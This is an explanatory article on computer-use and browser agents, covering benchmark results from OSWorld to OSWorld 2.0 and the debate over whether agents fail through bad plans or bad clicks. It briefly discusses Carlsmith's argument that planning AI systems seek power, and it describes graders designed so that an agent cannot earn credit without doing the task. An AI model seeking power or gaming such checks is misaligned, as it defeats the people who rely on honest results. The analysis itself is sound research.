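# Computer-use and browser agents: the gap between forming plans and executing them

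## How computer-use agents work and what is in dispute

Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes through commands or code. A browser agent does the same inside a web browser. The user types a request in ordinary language, such as looking up a flight from Mumbai to Stockholm for next Monday, and the agent works towards it one action at a time. Since 2024, researchers have observed that when these agents fail to finish a task, the steps they wrote down are often sensible. This matters outside software engineering because a well-known argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe applies only to systems that both make and execute plans.

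*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on real desktop software, includes a failed attempt to centre-align a heading in LibreOffice, a free office suite. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, controlled the mouse by writing short Python scripts, with comments to explain each line. The comments gave the correct steps: open the document, drag across the heading to select it, move to the centre-align button in the toolbar, and click. A person could have followed them and finished in seconds. But the model clicked a point 400 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 150 from the top. Its next comment described the text as still selected, and it clicked the same point again. It made a last, unsuccessful attempt at a spot higher and further left. Xie and colleagues describe the agent selecting irrelevant words and opening irrelevant menus.

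### The loop

A computer-use agent repeats one cycle until it stops, and its instruction stays the same throughout. The agent receives an observation of the computer but never directly receives the computer's state, which includes every open window, file, running process and unread message. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a screenshot, which shows only the application in the foreground, while the state includes all the processes behind it.

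A screenshot is the closest thing to what a person sees, and it works for any program with a visible interface, but the model has to estimate positions from pixels. On the web, an agent can read the page's HTML instead. Desktop systems offer an accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, menus and text fields that exists mainly for screen readers. The tree gives each element's name and position, but it is long. Even after Xie and colleagues cut it to five attributes per element, they needed a limit of about 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) each to fit 90% of observations. Some agents combine screenshots with this structured data by drawing a numbered box around every clickable element, so that the model can answer with a number and software can look up the coordinates. Sager and colleagues still recommend screenshots, because visual conventions are more consistent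 across programs than the underlying markup.

Given an observation, the model typically writes some reasoning and then the step it has chosen. The step may be as loose as "click the submit button", which no computer can run. Grounding turns that description into an executable action, either a click at exact coordinates or a reference to a particular element on the page. The surrounding software then issues the action. In OSWorld, this means a line of Python that moves the pointer, presses keys, drags or scrolls. The agent can also wait, declare the task finished, or declare it impossible. Newer systems go beyond the mouse and keyboard. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, describes an agent that mixes clicks with shell commands to inspect files and run scripts on the same machine.

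After each action, the agent receives a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the agent chooses to stop or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the original OSWorld experiments. Most designs take a screenshot only after an action, which, as Sager and colleagues point out, assumes that nothing on the computer changes between actions. If an email arrives while the model is choosing its next click, the agent will not see it until the next turn, and then only if it looks at the inbox.

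Researchers write one turn of the cycle as a formula:

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | I, hₜ, oₜ)

The subscript t is the step number. I is the instruction, oₜ is the current observation, and hₜ is the history of observations and actions before step t. π is the policy, the agent's method of choosing actions, and the vertical bar means "given". The policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and the tilde means the agent draws one action, aₜ, from that distribution, so two runs of the same task can diverge at the first click. In the LibreOffice case, I is the request to centre the heading, oₜ is the screen after the drag, hₜ contains the drag itself, and aₜ is the click at (400, 150).

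In principle, hₜ holds everything that has happened so far. But screenshots take up a lot of space, so designers shorten the history. Some keep only the past actions, some keep the last few images, and some replace old observations with text summaries. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep at most the three latest pairs of screenshot and action, and adds a term to the formula for memories retrieved from earlier tasks. With a shortened history, an agent late in a task of several hundred steps can use a number it saw at step 20 only if it wrote the number down or goes back to look.

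Choi and colleagues also describe how the computer responds to an action. The next observation, oₜ₊₁, comes from P(· | oₜ, aₜ), which the agent does not know. Any expectation it has about what a click will do comes from its own approximation of P, which is its world model. The formula for π has no symbol for a world model or a plan, so it fits a policy that weighs the likely results of several actions before choosing one as well as a policy that matches familiar-looking screens to familiar-looking clicks.

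### One model, or a planner and a grounder

Designers build the policy in two ways. In a single-model agent, one vision-language model (a model that reads images as well as text) takes in the instruction, history and screenshot and outputs a click with its coordinates. In a modular agent, a planner writes the next step in words and a separate grounding model finds the target on the screen. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) divides the work of Agent S2, a popular open-source agent, into retrieving information, planning the step, grounding it, acting, taking a screenshot and reflecting on the result.

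Pairing a model that plans well with one that locates screen targets well should help, because models are uneven in these skills. According to *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark that sorts tasks into levels from simple execution to coordinating several applications, general-purpose commercial models located targets poorly and often avoided the interface by typing commands or going straight to a web address. Models built for screen control located targets better but still had trouble with elements that carry no text. In a bachelor's thesis, Bauer (2025) used GPT-4o for planning and UI-TARS-7B, a smaller model that can also run alone, for clicking. The pair completed 23.3% of a set of OSWorld tasks, against 16.7% for UI-TARS alone, but the advantage disappeared as the tasks grew more complex. A gap of that size in one student project is also weak evidence. Sager and colleagues expect aids such as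 the numbered boxes to become unnecessary as vision models learn to give coordinates directly.

An agent's design also affects how much outsiders can learn about it. In a modular agent, the planner passes a written instruction to a separate grounding model, so researchers can read the instruction, swap the grounding model, or have a person carry out the step. A single model has no handoff where they can intervene like this. It may still write out its reasoning before it clicks, but the same network produces the words and the coordinates, and nothing guarantees that the coordinates follow from the words.

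### Agentic planning in Carlsmith's argument

The term "agentic planning" comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 Open Philanthropy report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Under his definition, a system must form plans and carry them out "in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world". His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it.

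According to Carlsmith, a system that thinks this way has a model of the world that links its possible actions, by cause and effect, to outcomes, and it uses that model to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by its own criteria. In the LibreOffice task, the model would represent what clicking a given button does to selected text, and the system would choose that click because it centres the heading. Carlsmith only requires a system to come close enough to this description that it can be used to predict the system's behaviour, and he excludes systems that merely write out a plan on request.

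Agentic planning is one of three conditions in the first premise of Carlsmith's six-premise argument. The premise is that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build systems that combine agentic planning with advanced capability and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. Strategic awareness means having models good enough to represent what gaining and keeping power over people would lead to. The argument relies on agentic planning to explain why a system with objectives would seek power. A system that selects actions for their expected outcomes has an incentive to acquire power because power helps with a wide range of objectives. If computer-use agents do not select actions this way, they lack that incentive and the argument does not apply to them,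 though they might still do harm as faulty software. The premise could still be true, because it concerns what people will be able to build by 2070 rather than what current agents do. Agentic planning also does not make a system dangerous by itself. Carlsmith counts the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an agentic planner, although it models only the game.

### Two hypotheses, and a doubt about the line between them

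One hypothesis is that computer-use agents do not plan in the required sense. A language model may have absorbed enough manuals and forum answers to reproduce the steps for centring a heading without any working expectation of what its next click will do. The comments in the script would then be closer to recitation than to a plan. Some recorded behaviour fits this hypothesis. *OS-MAP* reports that agents make reasonable high-level plans for simple tasks, but on tasks that span several applications it describes agents that filled in forms before reading the emails the forms depended on, and others that started a transaction before checking the wallet balance. These agents did steps in the wrong order, which more accurate clicking would not have prevented. Sager and colleagues also list limited planning among six gaps in the field, although their survey covers papers only up to 2024.

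The rival hypothesis is that the agents plan well but act badly. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, even though the code comments laid out detailed and accurate steps. They read this as a sign of "strong planning but weak execution capabilities". They had a similar impression of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model of the same period, which produced satisfactory overall solutions but mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C. However, the 75% figure counts every failed run that contained a misclick, and some of those runs might have failed anyway. The judgement about planning also rests on the comments, which show that the model could describe the right step but not that it chose its clicks by predicting their results.

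The hypotheses make different predictions about what would happen if a person with perfect aim carried out every step the agent describes. If the agent's planning is sound, most tasks should succeed. If the written steps are recitation, the sequence will go wrong as soon as something unexpected happens.

Both hypotheses assume that a given failure is one of either planning or acting, but a single failure may involve both. In another run reported by Xie and colleagues, the agent was told to reduce the brightness of a picture in GIMP, an image editor. It opened the Colors menu and named the right entry, Brightness-Contrast, but estimated the entry's position by assuming that menu items sit 28 pixels apart. The click opened the Shadows-Highlights dialog. The agent cancelled and guessed again, opening Exposure, then Color Balance, then Color Temperature, and along the way it retried positions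 that had already failed. Judging by the script, the agent planned correctly but clicked in the wrong place. Xie and colleagues nevertheless present the case as one of missing knowledge, in which the agent does not know which menu adjusts brightness. It seems at least as plausible that the agent lacked a usable model of the menu, since with one it would have used the position of each wrong entry to correct its next guess.

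Choi and colleagues try to sort failures by the stage of the loop at which they arise. Cognitive failure belongs to planning, visual state misunderstanding to perception, and grounding error to execution. A fourth category, hidden operation blindness, covers cases where the necessary command is in a closed menu or requires a keyboard shortcut. A language model labelled the runs and could give one run several labels. For GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld tasks, the four rates add up to about 250%, so the average failed run carried at least two and a half labels. This much overlap suggests that most failures have more than one cause, though GPT-5.4-mini is a small model and the mix may differ for stronger ones.

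In one of those runs, the task was to play an online video stream in VLC, a media player. The agent navigated correctly to the right dialog, misclicked the Play button, and then treated the task as complete. The misclick was a failure of execution, but the run ended because the agent wrongly assumed the click had worked, which Choi and colleagues would class as a cognitive failure. Their improved agent, which checks for errors and can consult examples of recovery, reopened the dialog with a keyboard shortcut and completed the task.

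Longer tasks seem to produce more failures of this mixed sort. For *OSWorld 2.0*, XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) built 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. They report that agents now perform local actions well but lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives mid-task and skip verification. In one workflow, an expense claim, the agent has to pull the correct amount from messy receipts, trace an order through email and bank records, and recover employee details from an earlier report, while a new email changes the task along the way. An agent might submit the claim without having read that email. Its plan would have been right when it was made, and every click may have been accurate, so the failure doesn't fit a division into bad plans and bad clicks. It falls under part (a) of Carlsmith's gloss, because the agent chose its actions using a model that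 no longer matched the world.

"Planning" therefore has two meanings here. When Xie and colleagues credit an agent with strong planning, they mean that it wrote down sensible steps. Carlsmith means that a system chooses actions based on their modelled outcomes and carries them through. An agent could do well on either measure and badly on the other. For example, a program that writes no reasoning might still choose its clicks by predicting their effects.

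## What success rates show, 2024 to 2026

A computer-use benchmark consists of a set of tasks, a computer on which agents attempt them, and a rule for deciding which attempts succeeded. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded. In 2024 the best agent on OSWorld finished about one task in eight, and by mid-2026 the leading agents finished more than four in five. On a successor benchmark with longer tasks, released in June 2026, the best agent at first finished about one in five.

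### How the benchmarks set and mark tasks

Each OSWorld task starts on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset to the same state before every run. The necessary files and windows are already in place, and the agent is given an instruction, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. When the agent stops, a script written for that task checks the result, typically by comparing a saved file with a correct copy, and returns a pass or a fail. Any method that produces the correct result passes, whether the agent duplicates the slides through the menus or edits the file with code.

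Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to browser agents in *WebArena*. Its 812 tasks run on working copies of sites such as an online shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service, hosted on the researchers' own servers. A program scores each task by comparing the agent's answer with the expected one or, if the task was to change the site, by checking that the change is there. The best agent in the original experiments used GPT-4 and completed about 14% of tasks, while people completed 78%. The copied sites stay the same from one run to the next, which makes the scoring dependable, but they lack the pop-ups and redesigns of the live web.

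*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue et al., 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. The sites change too often for a script to check results against a stored end state, so a person or a language model reviews the agent's screenshots and actions and decides whether it completed the task. The language model agreed with human judgments about 85% of the time, so when it scores the agents, a difference of a few points between two of them may come from the model's judging errors.

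### OSWorld from 2024 to 2026

Xie and colleagues found that the best agent of 2024 succeeded on about 12% of OSWorld tasks, compared with about 72% for people. The leading agent in *OSWorld-Human* (2025) reached 42.5%. GPT-5.4 passed the human figure in March 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *GPT-5.4 Becomes First AI to Surpass Human Computer Control Performance* (2026), a second-hand account of an OpenAI release. *OSWorld 2.0* later cited 83.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

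| Date | Who attempted the tasks | Tasks finished | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | People | about 72% | Xie and colleagues, original tasks |
| 2024 | Best agent | about 12% | Xie and colleagues, original tasks |
| 2025 | Best agent | 42.5% | *OSWorld-Human* |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | FoxxeLabs, revised tasks |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | *OSWorld 2.0*, revised tasks |
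| July 2026 | A company's agent | 90.2% | The company's own claim |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the benchmark in *OSWorld — AI computer use capabilities* and found that its maintainers keep changing it. A major update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks and produced OSWorld-Verified. By the time of the review, the maintainers had rewritten a further 10% of the instructions. Another 10% of tasks rely on live data from the web. The human figure comes from the original tasks, so the claim that agents now outperform people on OSWorld compares scores on two different sets of tasks. Even so, the revisions are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 12% to above 80%.

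Differences near the top of the table mean less because Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, including wrong answer keys, scoring scripts that were too strict or too lax, and instructions too ambiguous to follow. The gap between 83.5% and 90.2% is smaller than that error rate. Most tasks are also simple, needing fewer than ten clicks or text entries and a few minutes of a person's time, so an agent could do well on them without keeping track of much.

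### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

The median workflow in OSWorld 2.0 takes a skilled person 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the median task in the original OSWorld. Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the 108 workflows, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own jobs. The researchers host 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, so they can control what each site contains and inspect it afterwards. In some workflows a new message arrives while the agent is working, and in others the agent has to ask a simulated user a question, which the user answers from a limited set of facts.

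*OSWorld 2.0* divides each task into checkpoints, 27 on average, so that an agent that misses one last check after an hour of correct work gets partial credit instead of the same zero as an agent that did nothing. It tests the final state against all the checkpoints, in any order. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent met every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints met. Programs do most of the checking, while language models judge matters such as whether an email suits its context, which account for 11.5% of the total score. The designers also looked for ways an agent could earn credit without doing the work. For instance, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the program checks only the waypoints, a driving route would pass.

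Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in June 2026, with 20.6% binary completion and a 54.8% partial score when allowed up to 500 steps per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13% binary completion but used less than a fifth as many tokens. On the longest workflows, binary completion fell towards zero, though partial scores stayed high.

Binary completion is a severe standard when a task has many checkpoints, so that last pattern does not by itself show that agents cannot plan long tasks. Suppose an agent has an independent 97% chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints. Its chance of meeting them all is 0.97²⁷, or about 44%. With twice as many checkpoints, the same agent's chance would be about 19%.

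But small slips of this kind cannot explain the overall result, because the typical failed task was far from complete. Opus 4.8's average partial score was 54.8%, but that includes the 20.6% of tasks it finished, which each scored 100%. On the tasks it did not finish, the average was about 43% ((54.8 − 20.6) ÷ 79.4).

Companies have since published much higher numbers, most of them partial scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model it released in September 2026, gives a headline figure of 72.6%. This is a partial score on a subset of tasks that work without internet access, and the page gives no binary figure. The same table lists 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so on comparable terms Astra led Opus 5 by 2.4 points. The 72.6% is not comparable with the 20.6% from June, so the two figures do not show that completion more than tripled.

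Steel, a site that collects published scores, records both measures where it can find them. Its list mixes runs by the benchmark's creators with companies' tests of their own products:

| Agent | Partial score | Binary completion | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's creators |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, its developer |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
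| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | none given | OpenAI, its developer, on the offline subset |
| Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular AI, its developer and a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, its developer, with modified tasks and grading |

Excluding the Fable 5.1 run, which OpenAI also describes as using modified tasks and grading, the highest binary score is 32.0%. That is a real improvement in a few months, but much smaller than the partial scores suggest.

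The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Sai has a higher partial score than Muse Spark but completes fewer tasks. Steel lists two runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differ only in how much the model reasoned. More reasoning raised the partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%, while binary completion fell from 9.3% to 8.3%. The drop is one task out of 108, so it shows at most that passing more checkpoints did not lead to more completed tasks.

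Newer models came out in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions better computer use among the improvements. At the end of the month, Steel had no OSWorld 2.0 score for either company's new model. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI used a different test of multi-step professional work, Agents' Last Exam, for its comparison with Fable 5.2. OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point lead, again on a partial-credit measure.

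### What the final state leaves out

An agent can reach the correct final state while barely using the screen. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only the terminal, where the agent types text commands, and that a further 30% can rely heavily on Python scripts. Some models downloaded software packages to edit spreadsheets without opening them in the spreadsheet program. A pass is therefore weak evidence that an agent can click accurately. If inaccurate clicking caused most of the early failures, as Xie and colleagues believed, scores could have risen since 2024 because models learned to click or because they found ways to avoid clicking. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants the spreadsheet edited, and a script may be the better plan.

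Agents can also pass a task inefficiently. *OSWorld-Human* compares 16 agents with human routes, worked out by hand, for each of the 369 tasks. The best agent's success rate fell from 42.5% to 17.4% on the paper's strictest efficiency measure, and the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes most people less than 30 seconds.

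An agent may take surplus steps because it is repeating a click that missed, searching menus for a command, or checking work that was already correct. Timing data cannot distinguish these causes, since a bad click takes no longer to produce than a good one. *OSWorld-Human* broke down the running time of the Agent S2 system on 37 tasks and found that planning and reflection took 75% to 94% of it, and grounding only 3% to 6%. Those shares reflect the time it takes to call a large model with a long history.

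*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on the steps they take through a task. It divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which an agent must complete in order. Human annotators labelled every step of a set of recorded runs. The researchers used those labels to test a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a judge, then used it to mark the runs of 14 models. A task counts as finished only if the agent completed every subgoal that was possible on that machine.

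Claude Opus 5 finished 75.7% of OSWorld-Pro tasks and 83.4% of OSWorld tasks. The OSWorld-Pro tasks are different: they involve more applications, and some run on unusual versions of Linux. The gap between the scores therefore does not show how often Opus 5 skipped subgoals in its OSWorld successes. Comparing models on the same tasks is more useful. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 74.8% of OSWorld-Pro tasks, almost the same share as Opus 5, but it completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals, compared with 85.6% for Opus 5. Opus 5 left about twice the share of feasible subgoals unfinished.

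MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, scores 75.2% on OSWorld but finished only 28.9% of the OSWorld-Pro tasks. Only 39% of its steps involving clicks made progress towards a subgoal, compared with 92.5% for Opus 4.8. The scripting routes that Epoch AI described and the unfamiliar desktops may each explain part of the gap between its two scores.

These step-level figures are less reliable than the task scores. On a 100-point measure of agreement with the human labels, the judge scored 94.3 when deciding whether a step completed a subgoal, close to a second human reviewer's 97.6. When deciding whether a step made progress, it scored 74.7, compared with the reviewer's 94.1. That much error probably doesn't account for the gap between 39% and 92.5%, but it might account for smaller differences between models.

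Even a reliable count of subgoals would not separate bad planning from bad execution. Because each subgoal depends on the one before, a single early misclick can prevent the agent from completing any of the later ones, and the run will look much like that of an agent with no plan. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, MiniMax M3 stated that it intended to close a window but clicked in the wrong place. Comparing that stated intention with the coordinates of the click is the only way to identify this as an execution error, because the window would be open in the final state whether the agent had missed the button or had never planned to close it.

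## Forming a plan and predicting its effects

An agent has to choose a step before it acts, and designers disagree about how far ahead it should plan. A plan is a sequence of steps, and a prediction is a claim about what state the computer will be in after one of them. People usually combine the two. For example, someone who books a hotel in San Francisco expects their flight to land there. Language models readily produce plans, but it is less clear how much prediction goes into them.

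### When agents plan

The simplest agents decide what to do next at each turn of the loop, a format researchers call ReAct, for reasoning and acting. Any longer plan exists only in fragments of their earlier reasoning. Other agents write a list of subtasks before the first click and then work through it. The list helps them keep to their goal, but they write it after seeing only the opening screen.

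*Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that revises its plan after every subgoal. One component, the Manager, breaks the instruction into a list of subgoals. Another, the Worker, chooses clicks and keystrokes for the first subgoal until it classifies that subgoal as finished or failed. The Manager then uses the original instruction, the old list and the current screen to write a new list of the remaining subgoals. In the more common arrangement, which the paper calls reactive planning, the Manager would revise the list only after a failure.

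On 65 OSWorld tasks, revising the plan after every subgoal raised the success rate by 4.6 percentage points with a limit of 15 steps, and by 6.2 points with a limit of 50. Those gains amount to only three and four tasks, so they are only suggestive. For phone tasks, which are shorter, Agashe and colleagues left out the Manager and let the Worker decide step by step.

*BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) revises the plan even more often. GPT-4o writes a list of subtasks and marks each one as pending or completed. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained for screen control, carries them out. After every action, a third component, the Tracker, updates the marks, adjusts the remaining subtasks to fit what is on the screen, and decides whether to continue, stop or go back. The full agent completed 28.2% of OSWorld tasks. Without the Tracker, the agent kept its original list to the end and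 completed 23.6%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone completed 24.0%, so adding a larger model's plan without updating it did not measurably improve the results.

The Tracker's value comes partly from letting the agent abandon a failed approach. Lu and colleagues observed that agents usually detect an error several steps after making it, when undoing the last click is no longer enough. Their agent returns to an earlier screen that still has untried options, records the failed path, and writes a new plan that avoids it. It tried this in 35.8% of tasks, and about two-thirds of the attempts reached a usable state. The agent completed 26.3% of tasks when it could not go back in this way but the Tracker still updated the list. Updating the plan therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the ability to go back, although both differences are small.

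### One task at three levels of detail

In one OSWorld task that Agashe and colleagues illustrate, the agent must turn off "Dim screen when inactive" in the computer's settings, but no option there has exactly that name. The plans below are illustrations, not the agent's own words. They show how the same plan can be right at one level and wrong at the next.

| Level of detail | Plan | What must be true for it to work |
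|---|---|---|
| Outline | Open the settings, find the dimming option, turn it off | The computer has such an option somewhere |
| Menus | Open the settings, choose the Power panel, turn off "Dim screen when inactive" | The option is in that panel and has that name |
| Actions | Click the settings icon, click "Power", click the switch beside the label | Each item is on the screen when the agent clicks |

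The outline is correct, and someone who had never used that computer could have written it. The menu-level plan fails because it relies on a label that does not exist. The actions then fail too, since even a perfectly accurate grounding model cannot find a missing label. In a recording, the agent would seem unable to locate its target, although the mistake was in the plan.

Agent S2 completed the task because it replanned after seeing the real options and worked out which one the user meant. An agent with a fixed list of steps would have had to keep searching for the missing label or settle for something similar. It therefore matters how detailed a plan researchers examine when they credit an agent with good planning, because an outline that requires no knowledge of the program is weak evidence that the agent has a model of it.

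### How good the plans are

*OS-MAP* has 416 tasks at four levels. The user supplies the steps at the first level but only the goal at the second, where conditions are predictable. The third adds surprises such as pop-ups, and the fourth adds coordination across applications. UI-TARS-72B, the best single model in the July 2025 tests, completed 48% of tasks at the first level, 14% at the second, 1% at the third and none at the fourth. People completed 96%, 75%, 65% and 60% at the same levels.

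Planning may explain only part of the drop from 48% to 14%, because the two levels contain different tasks, the first has only 25 of them, and people also did worse at the second. A more informative comparison keeps the planner the same. GPT-4o alone completed 1.3% of the second-level tasks, but it completed 15.1% when *OS-MAP* paired it with GUI-Actor-7B, a small model that specialises in finding targets on the screen. Most of that gain presumably came from better execution of plans that GPT-4o could already write. The same pairing completed 1.8% of tasks at the third level and none at the fourth, so better execution was not enough once a task required the agent to adapt or coordinate.

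*OS-MAP* found two recurring faults in the plans themselves at the second level. Agents chose an option that resembled the right one. For example, an agent that had to find all albums by Taylor Swift searched for the album called *Taylor Swift*. Agents also dropped constraints. One was asked to delete the YouTube entries from a browser's history and set about deleting the whole history. More accurate clicking would have made this error worse, because the agent would have been more likely to succeed in deleting everything. In both cases, a short outline of the plan would have seemed fine because it would have left out the detail that was wrong.

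Lu and colleagues go further and call weak planning the main reason that agents of this kind now fail. They cite earlier work for this rather than counting their own agent's failures. In one of the studies they cite, Agashe and colleagues sorted Agent S2's failures on a subset of OSWorld and found that planning failures were the most common, ahead of the grounding errors that earlier studies had blamed for most failures.

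That ranking depends partly on the agent and partly on the categories. Agent S2 passes its clicks to specialist grounding models. If those models prevent many misclicks, planning errors will make up a larger share of the remaining failures even if the plans are no worse. The categories also define planning narrowly. Agashe and colleagues count a planning failure if the Manager's list was inadequate, a navigation failure if the Worker could not find an element, and an interaction failure if it lacked the knowledge to operate one. Carlsmith's definition of planning requires a model of what actions lead to, so many of the navigation and interaction failures would also count as planning failures under it, and the narrow count may understate how often planning fails.

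### The dispute over whether language models can plan

The case against language-model planning comes largely from automated planning, the study of how to find a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Its problems come with a complete description of the world, including each action's preconditions (what must be true before the action is possible) and effects (what is true afterwards). In a delivery problem, a truck can drive from Paris to London only if it is in Paris and a road connects the two cities. Afterwards it is in London and no longer in Paris. Software can check any proposed plan by applying these rules one action at a time.

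Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is the best-known defender of the view that language models cannot plan unaided. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that planning requires knowledge about the domain, including what the actions do and how they are usually combined. It also requires the ability to assemble that knowledge into a plan that will run, even when one step uses up or undoes something that another step needs. They accept that language models are rich, if unreliable, sources of domain knowledge, but claim that the models lack the ability to assemble it. They think readers confuse the two because a plan for a wedding, for example, can look complete if nobody tries to carry it out.

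Kambhampati and colleagues' main evidence is that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans, over a range of test problems, ran without errors and reached the goal. They also tested Claude 3 Opus on Blocksworld, a standard problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. It solved 356 of 600 instances from a plain description, but none when they disguised the names of the actions and objects. The underlying problem was identical, and the change makes no difference to a conventional planning program. They conclude that the models were retrieving approximate memories of similar plans.

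In tests on graph colouring, where connected points in a network must have different colours, GPT-4 was no better at recognising correct solutions than at producing them. Its score fell when it criticised its own answers, because it rejected correct colourings it had already found. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommend having language models propose plans and separate, reliable software test them.

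This account supports the hypothesis that computer-use agents repeat plans from memory. High scores on short desktop tasks do not refute it, because, as Kambhampati and colleagues point out, a model can seem to plan when its environment lets it recover from mistakes. Desktops often allow this. For example, an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it and try another.

The claim that language models fail at formal planning problems has since become hard to defend. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems from eight domains of a 2023 planning competition. The models received each problem's formal description and had to return a complete plan without tools. Software checked every action. The classical planning programs used for comparison had 30 minutes per problem.

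| System | Type | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical program | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Classical program | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

These problems were much harder than those in the earlier tests. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the common benchmark, and some valid plans had hundreds of steps. GPT-4.1 lost its few successes when the names were replaced with random strings, as Kambhampati's account predicts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of its 245 successes.

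Corrêa and colleagues reasonably conclude that recall of familiar puzzles cannot account for this result, though it might explain some of it. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the puzzle behind the random names in four of the eight domains. It never did in the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer problems there in total than with ordinary names.

The best language models still performed unevenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34. The models also used far more computing power than the classical programs, which solve many of these problems within seconds on a single processor core. A language model's plan is also not guaranteed to be valid, so Kambhampati's advice to check plans with separate software still applies.

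A larger limitation for computer-use agents is that Corrêa and colleagues told the models the effects of every action. They supplied the domain knowledge and tested whether the models could assemble actions into a plan, the ability Kambhampati said language models lack. A desktop agent isn't given the effects of its actions. In the screen-dimming example, assembling the steps is trivial, and the hard part is knowing what the settings contain. A model could therefore be excellent at formal planning and still write poor plans for unfamiliar software.

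Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, divide the ability in another way. They put 1,040 questions about planning problems to open models from three families, none larger than 27 billion parameters. Some questions concern a single action, such as whether it is possible now or what will be true after it. Others concern the whole problem, such as whether any sequence of actions can ever reach a given state. The researchers then fitted the kind of statistical model that examiners use to estimate students' abilities. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from giving each language model two abilities and multiplying the results:

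p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the terms are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the second term is 0.3, raising the first from 0.6 to 0.95 increases the chance of a correct answer only from 18% to about 29%.

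Larger models and written reasoning improved the ability to judge single actions, but the ability to judge what is reachable hardly changed, even when the models could keep files of explored states and dead ends. Huang and colleagues tested only fairly small models, and the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that the plateau may not last. If the plateau did hold for computer-use agents, they would be good at choosing a plausible next click but poor at noticing that their route cannot reach the goal. Agashe and colleagues do report that Agent S2 sometimes failed to recognise impossible tasks.

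*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks closer to everyday computer work, but without a screen. The agents call tools by name, such as a function that returns a city's coordinates, so a failure cannot be a misclick. In the paper's system, software uses the tool descriptions to work out which tools supply the inputs that others need. A language model turns the user's request into goals, and a search program finds the shortest sequence of tools that meets them.

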